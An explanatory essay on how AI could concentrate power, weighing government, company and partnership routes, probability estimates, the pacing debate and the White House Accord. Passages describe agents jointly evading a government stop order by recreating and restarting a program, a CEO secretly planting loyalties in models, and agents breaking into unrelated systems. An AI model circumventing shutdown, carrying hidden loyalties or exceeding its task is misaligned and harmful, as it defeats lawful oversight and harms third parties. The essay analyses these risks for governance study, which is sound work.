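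The last step of the argument is the weakest for a government that rules one country among many. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman start with an institution that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to set up and have given the means to defend itself. Their argument covers how such an institution could endure, but not how a dictator could get into that position. Until he does, other countries can invade his country, outgrow it or arm his opponents. Holden Karnofsky used lock-in to argue that this could be the most important century in history, but he counted it among the weakest parts of his case. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, he called his main discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy".

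Premise 5 requires far less than a million years. A regime with a 0.7% chance of losing power each year would have even odds of lasting a century, and by then almost everyone who remembered living under a different regime would be dead.

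## Routes to control by a few people, and how likely they are

Each of the five premises covers one part of how control could become concentrated. To estimate how likely that is, researchers have to combine the parts into routes, which are series of events that could put particular people in charge.

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) estimates a roughly 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that developers solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. The post also appeared in the newsletter of Forethought, the research group where Davidson and Hadshar work.

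"Fewer than 25" is a strict test. A dictator who ruled one large country wouldn't meet it, and neither would a party whose 500 leading members shared control of the whole world. Lesser degrees of control, which premises 4 and 5 also cover, could be much more likely.

### Why most of the risk involves a head of government

Routes involving heads of government make up more than half of the 23%. The two most likely routes are an autocracy pulling ahead of the democracies in AI and an elected leader joining forces with one of the top AI companies. Routes led by the head of an AI company add up to only about 8%, which nonplus says is mainly because the company's own government could spot the threat and step in.

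An autocrat would have the least left to do to take full control of his own country. He already commands the army and the police, so agents would only have to replace the people whose cooperation he still needs. Controlling other countries would be harder. The best models currently come from American companies, so his country would have to catch up first and then overpower several rich states, some of them with nuclear weapons.

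An elected leader may start with better AI but faces more obstacles at home, including courts, lawmakers, the next election and officials who might refuse orders. He needs the company's models, and could shut the company down if it didn't work with him. Their partnership removes the biggest obstacle each faces, which probably helps explain why this route ranks so high. For example, the company could supply agents loyal only to him, and he could classify the project so that outsiders couldn't inspect them.

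Company leaders still account for about a third of the total, which is a large share if they would have to defeat their own government.

### Multiplying the steps of a route

The usual way to estimate a route's likelihood is to divide the route into steps and multiply their probabilities. The example below does this for a partnership between an elected leader and a company, with made-up numbers that only show the method.

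| Step | Chance, if the earlier steps have happened |
|---|---|
| A company in a democracy builds superintelligence first | 80% |
| The head of government is willing to seize power | 30% |
| The company helps | 50% |
| Courts, lawmakers and officials fail to stop them | 50% |
| Their country overpowers all others, and fewer than 25 people control it | 50% |

0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.03, or 3%.

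If the courts and the legislature get models as good as the president's, and this cuts the chance that they fail from 50% to 10%, the probability of this route drops from 3% to 0.6%. Cutting the probability of any other step to a fifth would have the same effect.

The overall risk would fall much less. If this route accounted for 3 of the 23 percentage points, the total would fall to 20.6%. A step that many routes share matters more. Almost any group that wants to control everyone's future has to overpower other countries or win them over. If the chance of that halved on every route, the total would halve to 11.5%.

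Small errors in the table's estimates greatly change the route's overall probability. Nobody can judge a president's willingness to seize power to within 10 percentage points. The overall probability would be 7.8% if every number in the table were 10 points higher, and 0.9% if every number were 10 points lower.

The result also depends on how many steps someone divides the route into. Most people would be comfortable giving a plausible-sounding step an 80% chance. Five such steps have a combined chance of 33%, and ten have 11%, even if the ten describe the same events in more detail. People often make this worse by judging each step on its own, without assuming that the earlier steps have already happened. A president who has already won over the leading AI company probably has friends in the legislature too, so the fourth step is more likely than it would be for an average president.

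Dividing the outcome into more routes has the opposite effect. Ten independent routes at 3% each give a 26% chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.97^10), while someone asked about the outcome as a whole might have said 10%. The total can be too high because few people will assign a probability as low as 0.1% to a route that has a name and a believable story. An estimate that combines many routes, like the 23%, can contain both this error and the first.

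nonplus gives wide ranges and is open about where the numbers come from, which is a mixture of gut estimates and a simple model that takes more detailed gut estimates as its inputs. The arithmetic can make these judgements consistent, but it can't add evidence. The ranking of the routes is probably more trustworthy than the total, because a mistake that affects all the routes equally leaves their order unchanged.

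### From one institution to everything

80,000 Hours sorts routes by how people gain power, while the November estimate sorts them largely by who gains it. In a power grab, someone uses AI to seize an institution, for instance through a military coup. Economic forces could make a few people so rich that they can easily influence institutions or bypass them. Epistemic interference makes most people less able to understand what is happening and to act together. The three routes could reinforce one another, since rich people can buy political influence and it is easier to take power from a confused public. Experts who spoke to 80,000 Hours disagreed about which route matters most.

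Its invented scenario combines them. In 2029 an American company called Apex AI automates AI research, with Chinese competitors close behind. The US government puts all American AI development under a council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and also supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2032 AI companies pay most federal taxes. The president proposes to block a merger that would give Apex 60% of the computing power used for American AI, but the council's models predict economic collapse, and he backs down. By 2035 the executives could seize control openly, but they don't need to, because their systems already steer every major decision.

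This is hard to classify as a government route or a company route, because the government creates the council but the executives end up running it. Suppose the partnership between a leader and a company accounted for 6 of the 23 points, and half of those cases ended like the Apex story. Counting that half as company routes would raise the companies' share from 8 points to 11 without changing how likely any outcome is. Counting it under both headings would be worse, because it would inflate the total by 3 points.

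Some routes involve no seizure of power. In one that Hadshar described to 80,000 Hours, elections continue, the candidate offering the most generous benefits wins, and voters are content because they are getting richer, while a handful of oligarchs decide on foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe. An estimate made by multiplying the probabilities of separate steps can easily miss such a route, because the route has no single event to assign a probability to.

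The profile also gives good reasons for doubt. Mature democracies almost never have coups, and democracies rarely slide all the way into dictatorship. Most people with power have an interest in preventing its extreme concentration, because they might lose out to a rival. Somebody who captured even the most powerful government would still be far from controlling the future.

Two proposals describe how someone might cover that distance. Davidson and colleagues suggest that a person who wanted to rule the world might do best to stage a coup in the country that leads in AI, probably the United States, and expand their control from there. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes a route that may not need a coup. The first project to build artificial general intelligence has to decide who has the final say over how the system behaves, and the obvious choice is the project's own governing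 board. The board would then control that system and the later ones it builds, and after a large enough intelligence explosion, the project could effectively become a world government. Most boards have fewer than 25 members, so very few people would hold this power. This route depends almost entirely on premise 3, and it fails if other projects catch up within months.

### When an order to stop doesn't work

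The low estimate for company leaders assumes that governments can stop a company. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) describes one way governments could lose that ability inside the data centres. It defines compute-sovereignty capture as civilian authorities losing an essential form of control over important computing, such as the power to shut down a program, with no independent way to get it back. The authorities may still have all their legal powers and even own the hardware.

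In the model, the government has ordered a high-risk AI program to stop. Five agents run the infrastructure, each with a narrow and sensible job. The scheduling agent can classify a program as critical and create a standby copy of it. The continuity agent restarts critical programs that go down. The stop order covers only the copies that existed when the government issued it, so the scheduling agent can make a new copy and the continuity agent can start it without either breaking a rule. Three of the agents can get the same result another way if one of them flags the official who gave the order as unauthorised, which cancels the stop.

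Five agents can form 31 groups (2^5 − 1, counting single agents), and 10 of those groups can restart the program despite the order to stop it. No single agent can do so from the normal starting state, so an inspector who checked the agents one by one from that state would find no way to restart the program. Repeating the order helps only for a while, because the scheduler can make another copy. A lasting stop has to cover all later copies, stay in force when equipment fails, and require proof of where a program came from. It would also block some legitimate restarts.

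The same problem affects emergency powers. In the model, the agents get their permissions from four emergency measures approved by different offices. Each measure is safe by itself, but two of the six possible pairs allow the program to restart, and each of those pairs combines measures from different offices. Officials could therefore approve a dangerous combination without anyone having seen both measures.

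Sahoo and Shenk derived all this by hand for a single design, with no code or experiment, and they stress that it doesn't demonstrate any political outcome. The agents in their model don't plan or learn, and nobody gains power, so the paper gives no probability to compare with the 23% estimate. It is relevant to one step on the company routes. They point out that agents could remain fully under the control of a provider or a faction after the lawful authority has lost control of them. A company that set the permissions could arrange this deliberately. But a government that can still send engineers to cut the power has an independent way to stop the program, so full capture is much harder to achieve than the failure of an order.

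### Companies or governments

Researchers disagree about which route is the greater danger. Cotra worries that a leading company could become stronger than the state. Linch, a reader, replied to her essay that partial or full nationalisation is much more likely, with the executive branch controlling which models companies release and what goals developers give them. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs*, an earlier version of the profile, also includes military leaders and hostile foreign governments that find a way to control AI weapons.

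Events in the United States in 2026 gave both sides evidence, and they suggest that a government may have the power to stop an AI company but choose not to use it. In June the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two best models with a single order, which is strong evidence that a state can still stop a company. On 29 September, however, President Trump and executives of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, objects that the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and that no public authority will receive reports or impose penalties. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that the White House also launched a task force with six leading developers and that the director of national intelligence may let the industry set up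 its own regulatory body.

This closeness suggests that the partnership route could begin for ordinary reasons, such as security or competition with China, long before either partner thought of seizing power. It isn't evidence that anyone is plotting, since governments have worked with arms manufacturers for generations without staging coups together.

A company is more likely to take control if the government can't see what it is doing. *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (Kastner, 2025) describes a chief executive who creates a secret loyalty in the company's models by covertly subverting their training. If outsiders can't verify what happens in training, the government may not know there is anything to react to. Suppose the 8% for company leaders assumes a 20% chance that a government fails to notice or act in time. If the true chance is 40%, the 8% becomes 16%, and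 company leaders are about as dangerous as heads of government. The disagreement is therefore partly about the chance of such a failure, which governments can reduce by employing enough experts and getting them inside the companies.

A company could also gain power slowly and openly. Stead and Hobbs give the example of a developer that makes its AI widely available but keeps almost all of the economic benefit. The government could tax the profits at any point, at least until it came to depend on them.

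Heads of government look like the greater danger for now, because a company leader would need either a very large lead or a deception that lasts for years. The relative danger from company leaders would grow if armed forces came to rely on one company's models for their own defence, because the state would then need that company's cooperation to act against the company itself.

### What the assumption about alignment leaves out

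The 23% applies only if superintelligence arrives this century and alignment is solved, and both are among the most disputed questions in the field. If someone thinks the first has an 80% chance and the second a 50% chance given the first, the probability that all three things happen is

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.23 ≈ 0.09, or 9%.

The other 91% includes unsafe futures too, some in which AI systems take control themselves and others in which a few people gain control with AI that falls short of superintelligence.

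Alignment can also be "solved" in different senses. Borretti (2026), in *Possible Futures*, distinguishes AI that reliably follows its operator's intentions from AI that follows an impersonal system of values. In his tree of possible futures, concentrated power appears on the branch where AI follows its operators and only a few superintelligences exist. He expects mutual deterrence if there are many superintelligences and a world state if there is only one. The November estimate assumes AI that follows its operators. If developers instead built systems that would refuse to help anyone seize power, they would have solved alignment in another sense, and most of the routes to control would become much harder.

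The estimate also depends on where the blurry line between control by people and control by AI is drawn, because a ruler whose AI advisers make all his plans could count as one of the 25 or as a figurehead. *New 80k problem profile*, a post introducing the profile, mentions another objection to drawing that line, that most of the future's value would be lost either way. This objection is about how bad the outcome would be, so it doesn't change the likelihood.

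Because the 23% is conditional, it also can't be added directly to an unconditional probability. Suppose someone believes there is an unconditional 20% chance that AI systems take over. Adding the 23% would wrongly give a 43% chance that either AI or a tiny group ends up in control. Under the assumptions above, the correct sum is about 29%, plus the chance that a few people gain control without superintelligence or with AI they can't fully trust.

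## Whether slowing the race would itself concentrate control

In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, the race is safest when one team is far ahead, but that lead gives the team more power. In Gan's model, a common rule makes racing safer, but it gives more power to whoever writes and enforces it. A government that can order every AI company to slow down can probably also decide which of them may carry on.

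### The call for pacing

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Dario Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing AI development, because no company or country wants to slow down alone. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Sam Altman said the same month that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

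In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must slow down. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He now favors slowing down because AI has begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and because the agents in the Hugging Face incident attacked targets unrelated to their task. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thinks an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

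His plan has three steps.

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed to this immediately and wants governments to require it of the others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress", with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones that each side can verify.

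Within days, Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed Dario Amodei's call to slow down (Wheatley, 2026). So did Demis Hassabis, according to Fudenberg and Koh.

### Would limits protect the companies that are ahead?

In *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses*, the writer Cory Doctorow (2026) argues that a slowdown would rescue AI companies from competition. He reasons that customers can switch chatbots easily, so no company can stop paying for better models without soon losing business. The companies could escape by agreeing not to compete, but antitrust law forbids that, and Chinese open-weight models, which he estimates are only four months behind, would take their customers. If the government accepts that superintelligence threatens human survival, he says, it will have to permit such an agreement, and the companies can ask it to ban the open models too. Fudenberg and Koh cite both Doctorow and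 Horowitz as warning that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits.

Other critics think Amodei means what he says. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, grants that the wish to pace AI development may be sincere but points out that extra time would also help the leading companies strategically. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes Amodei's concern is real but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public, and that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit the company.

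A company can profit from a rule that everyone else also needs, so we can't judge the rule by the company's motives. Doctorow thinks the fear of superintelligence is hype, which is hard to reconcile with a year in which several developers' agents broke into real systems. But his economic argument could be right even if the danger is real. Amodei promises that coordinated pacing would not mean "sacrificing commercial advantage". He presumably means that a company won't fall behind by slowing down if its rivals slow down too, but then no company would catch up with the leader.

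The design of the limits determines whether they would keep competitors in their current order. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of limits, and each affects smaller rivals differently.

- **Input limits** restrict the resources that go into AI development. If every company may spend 10% of its computing power on research, one with ten times as many chips still does ten times as much. If all companies get the same absolute allowance, the leader loses that advantage.
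- **Safety gates** are standards a company must meet before it goes further. If passing one costs $50 million, that is 0.5% of revenue for a company earning $10 billion a year and half of revenue for one earning $100 million. The gate is much less of a barrier to newcomers if it applies only to the most capable models.
- **Speed limits** cap progress over a given period. Suppose the leader is at 100 on some scale of capability and a rival is at 60. If the rule lets any company gain at most 10 points a year, the rival stays 40 behind forever. If it restricts only the most advanced model in the industry, a rival that gains 25 points a year draws level in the third year.

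The last version would do the opposite of what Doctorow fears. Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium works similarly, since a firm that is behind always races to catch up while the leader may wait for it. A ban on open-weight models would be much harder to defend against Doctorow's charge. Amodei's outline of the three steps doesn't mention such a ban, but American companies would have a strong reason to ask for one if they slowed down and Chinese developers didn't.

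Antitrust law is an obstacle to the second step. An article in Lawfare argues that uncertainty about the law already discourages AI companies from working together on safety, and that policymakers could protect such cooperation more clearly. They would have to be careful, because technology companies have colluded before. Doctorow's examples include a secret agreement not to poach one another's engineers. An exemption could cover safety tests and the speed of research but exclude prices, wages and customers. It could also require companies to publish their agreements. Customers would still be worse off, because the companies would be agreeing to improve their products more slowly.

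Slowing down could also keep control more dispersed, for two reasons. First, a lead of a few months means a smaller gap in capability when progress is slower. Second, Leicht expects frightened politicians to act sooner or later. If nobody has prepared a measured way to slow down, he thinks, they may shut down a company or two, or take over decisions about who can build and use AI, which would come close to nationalisation.

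### What the White House Accord requires

On 29 September, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of NVIDIA. The accord calls for four layers of controls and audits at companies that train and deploy frontier models.

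1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, and makes sure they don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

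The accord creates no legal requirements or penalties. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Trump compared it to a constitution and presented it as proof that a divided industry can govern itself. Earlier that day, he had promised not to "stifle" the technology. His adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

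The companies gave their own reasons. Zuckerberg stressed that the public needs to be confident the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Huang said that "safety is how trust is earned". Amodei called the accord only "a start", and its text allows for later laws.

The accord's main weakness is that reports of what a company's staff have done wrong go to its directors and not to any public authority. At Meta, Zuckerberg holds most of the votes, so he can replace those directors. Görgen relays a New York Times report that OpenAI employees warned managers about poor monitoring months before the Hugging Face incident, and that managers answered that testing had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. Under the accord, a warning like that should reach the directors, which would be an improvement, but it wouldn't have to reach the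 victims. OpenAI learned in August that one of its agents had broken into the website of Medicare, Australia's public health system, and told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox.

The accord doesn't limit speed either, which is why Gan expects it to leave the race as it is. To its credit, it doesn't create an authority that somebody could capture, but the next step might. Görgen reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind plan to launch their own standards body by early 2027, which would decide how companies report incidents. If governments later made those standards compulsory, three of the leading companies would have written the rules for everyone who wants to compete with them.

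The administration has already moved somewhat away from self-policing. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that after Anthropic disclosed the false police tip in October, the White House said that reporting such incidents and repairing the harm "is not optional".

### One authority or many

An old argument for dispersing power is that it protects people even when the powerful are selfish. Courts, companies and rival politicians can block a would-be tyrant for their own reasons, as long as each has the means to resist.

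A newer argument, about moral diversity, is that if a few people decide the long-term future, probably none of them will care enough about whatever turns out to matter most. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* tries to estimate how many people should share power. In its simplest model, most powerful people don't mind what happens to distant resources in space. A rare few would devote those resources to what is truly good, and equally rare rivals want them for something incompatible. The good achieved is the first group's share of the two groups combined, or zero if neither is present. Forethought then adds "destroyers", any one of whom would ruin everything.

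Suppose 1 person in 10,000 belongs to the first group, 1 in 10,000 is a rival and 1 in a million is a destroyer. With N people in power, the expected share of the possible good is about

½ × (1 − 0.9998^N) × 0.999999^N.

| People in power | Chance that anyone wants the distant resources | Chance of no destroyer | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.5% | almost 100% | 0.25% |
| 10,000 | 86% | 99% | 43% |
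| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 37% | 18% |

Overall, Forethought estimates that between 10,000 and a million people should share power, but it says the figure is very sensitive to guesses. It suspects the best number is higher because the model leaves out fairness and the tendency of power grabs to put bad people in charge. It also doubts that one person bent on destruction could do so much damage alone.

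The calculation gives little reason to prefer five AI companies to one, because even five companies have few directors between them. If those directors are also alike, they represent even fewer views. But Forethought expects people to think better about their values when equals disagree with them, and expects most of that benefit to come from going from one ruler to between 10 and 100. Moral diversity beyond that requires the public to have a say in what the companies do.

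The best argument for a single authority is in the destroyer column. If any one of ten developers could cause a catastrophe, everyone's risk depends largely on the most reckless one, and the other nine can do little about it, however careful they are. An authority over all ten could stop the reckless one, but it could also make a terrible mistake that nobody could overrule.

That argument supports an authority that can stop dangerous projects, a narrower power than running the only project. An aviation regulator, for example, can ground an aircraft without owning an airline. Amodei used this comparison in June to argue for compulsory technical testing of frontier models. This narrower power can also be abused if officials can apply it to whomever they like. The Center for American Progress raised this concern about the June export controls on Anthropic.

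### Four ways to organise AI development

| Arrangement | Racing | Who could abuse it | Who could stop them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many competing labs | Strong | A lab that pulls far ahead, or a government that plays labs off against each other | Rival labs and governments; courts |
| A few labs under a common rule | Weaker, if the rule limits speed | The labs, by shutting out newcomers; officials, by enforcing the rule selectively | Courts, legislatures and outside auditors |
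| One national or international project | Ends among the labs that join | The project's leaders and the governments that direct them | Other states, and legislatures that can see inside |
| Wide open release | Weaker, if everyone publishes at once | Anyone with the model, especially those with the most chips | Defenders with the same model |

Competition among many labs is a good defence against a company that wants to rule, but a weaker one against a government, which can replace a supplier that refuses a request with one that agrees, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic.

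When a few labs are under a common rule, the regulator is the weak point. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* argues that only the federal government has the classified intelligence and expertise to judge weapons risks. That is a good reason to involve it, but a regulator that oversees only a handful of companies will also depend on them for information. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that large companies dominated the attendee list for the August meeting about the government's unpublished testing framework. Altman has also floated giving the government 5% of OpenAI, which could bring the two sides closer still. At the valuation of about $1.4 trillion that OpenAI was reportedly seeking in September, the stake would be worth about $70 billion, and the government would lose part of that whenever its regulator held the company back.

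A single national project would end the race between the country's own companies. It could make the race with other countries worse, because they might assume the project was military. It would also leave a would-be dictator with much less to do, because the best models, the chips and the experts would already be under one chain of command, probably a secret one.

An international project would spread control among governments, if they could agree on one. The United States proposed something similar for atomic energy in 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would have controlled dangerous nuclear work everywhere, and America would have given up its bombs once the controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted America to destroy its bombs first, and the plan failed. Governments that did agree on a project would still have to balance preventing abuse against being able to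 act. If four of five governments had to approve each large training run, four would have to collude to misuse the project, but any two could block a run that the other three thought urgent.

Open release gives everyone the model but not the computers to run it on, so it disperses power less than it seems to.

Having a few labs operate under a common rule looks like the best compromise, mainly because other institutions can correct its failures more easily. A court can strike down an unfair rule, but it can't easily break up a secret project that the country relies on for its defence or recall a model from everyone who has downloaded it.

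### Safeguards that serve both aims

Outside auditors can reduce racing by showing each company that its rivals are keeping to the limits, and can catch a company building something in secret. But they have to be independent. Karpf compares Amodei's embedded evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron. He argues that evaluators who earn a fifth of what the engineers beside them earn will eventually apply for the engineers' jobs. Bank supervisors can do similar work inside banks because the law puts them there. AI evaluators could have the same standing if a statute guaranteed their access, a levy on the whole industry paid them well, and they had to wait a few years before joining a company they had inspected. If their reports went to the legislature as well as to a regulator, an administration couldn't use the reports only against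 companies it disliked.

Buying from several suppliers keeps the government from depending on one company, and it gives companies in second or third place an income, so they have less reason to take risks to come first. But it also makes a supplier that insists on limits easier to replace. Putting the same legal limits in every contract would solve this, because changing supplier wouldn't remove them. A government could also buy only from developers that pass safety tests. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warns that this kind of rule, which OpenAI's blueprint includes, depends on conditions the blueprint doesn't state. One is that evaluators agree on how to test suppliers, since officials can't compare them fairly otherwise.

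*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* argues that rules set in advance will probably restrain dominant AI companies better than antitrust cases brought afterwards. Such rules could require large cloud companies to serve rival developers on equal terms, which would help newcomers without rewarding speed. But advance rules can also remain in force after they stop being useful, or come under the control of the companies they were meant to restrain, which is a reason to give them an expiry date.

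An expiry date forces whoever benefits from a limit to justify it again, but it is a weak protection if renewal becomes routine. Congress put an expiry date on 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act in 2001, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. An expiry date can also encourage racing, because a company that knows a speed limit will end in December can stockpile chips and start a huge training run in January. A safer design would let emergency powers over particular companies lapse quickly and would lift a speed limit that binds everyone in stages, each depending on what the auditors find.
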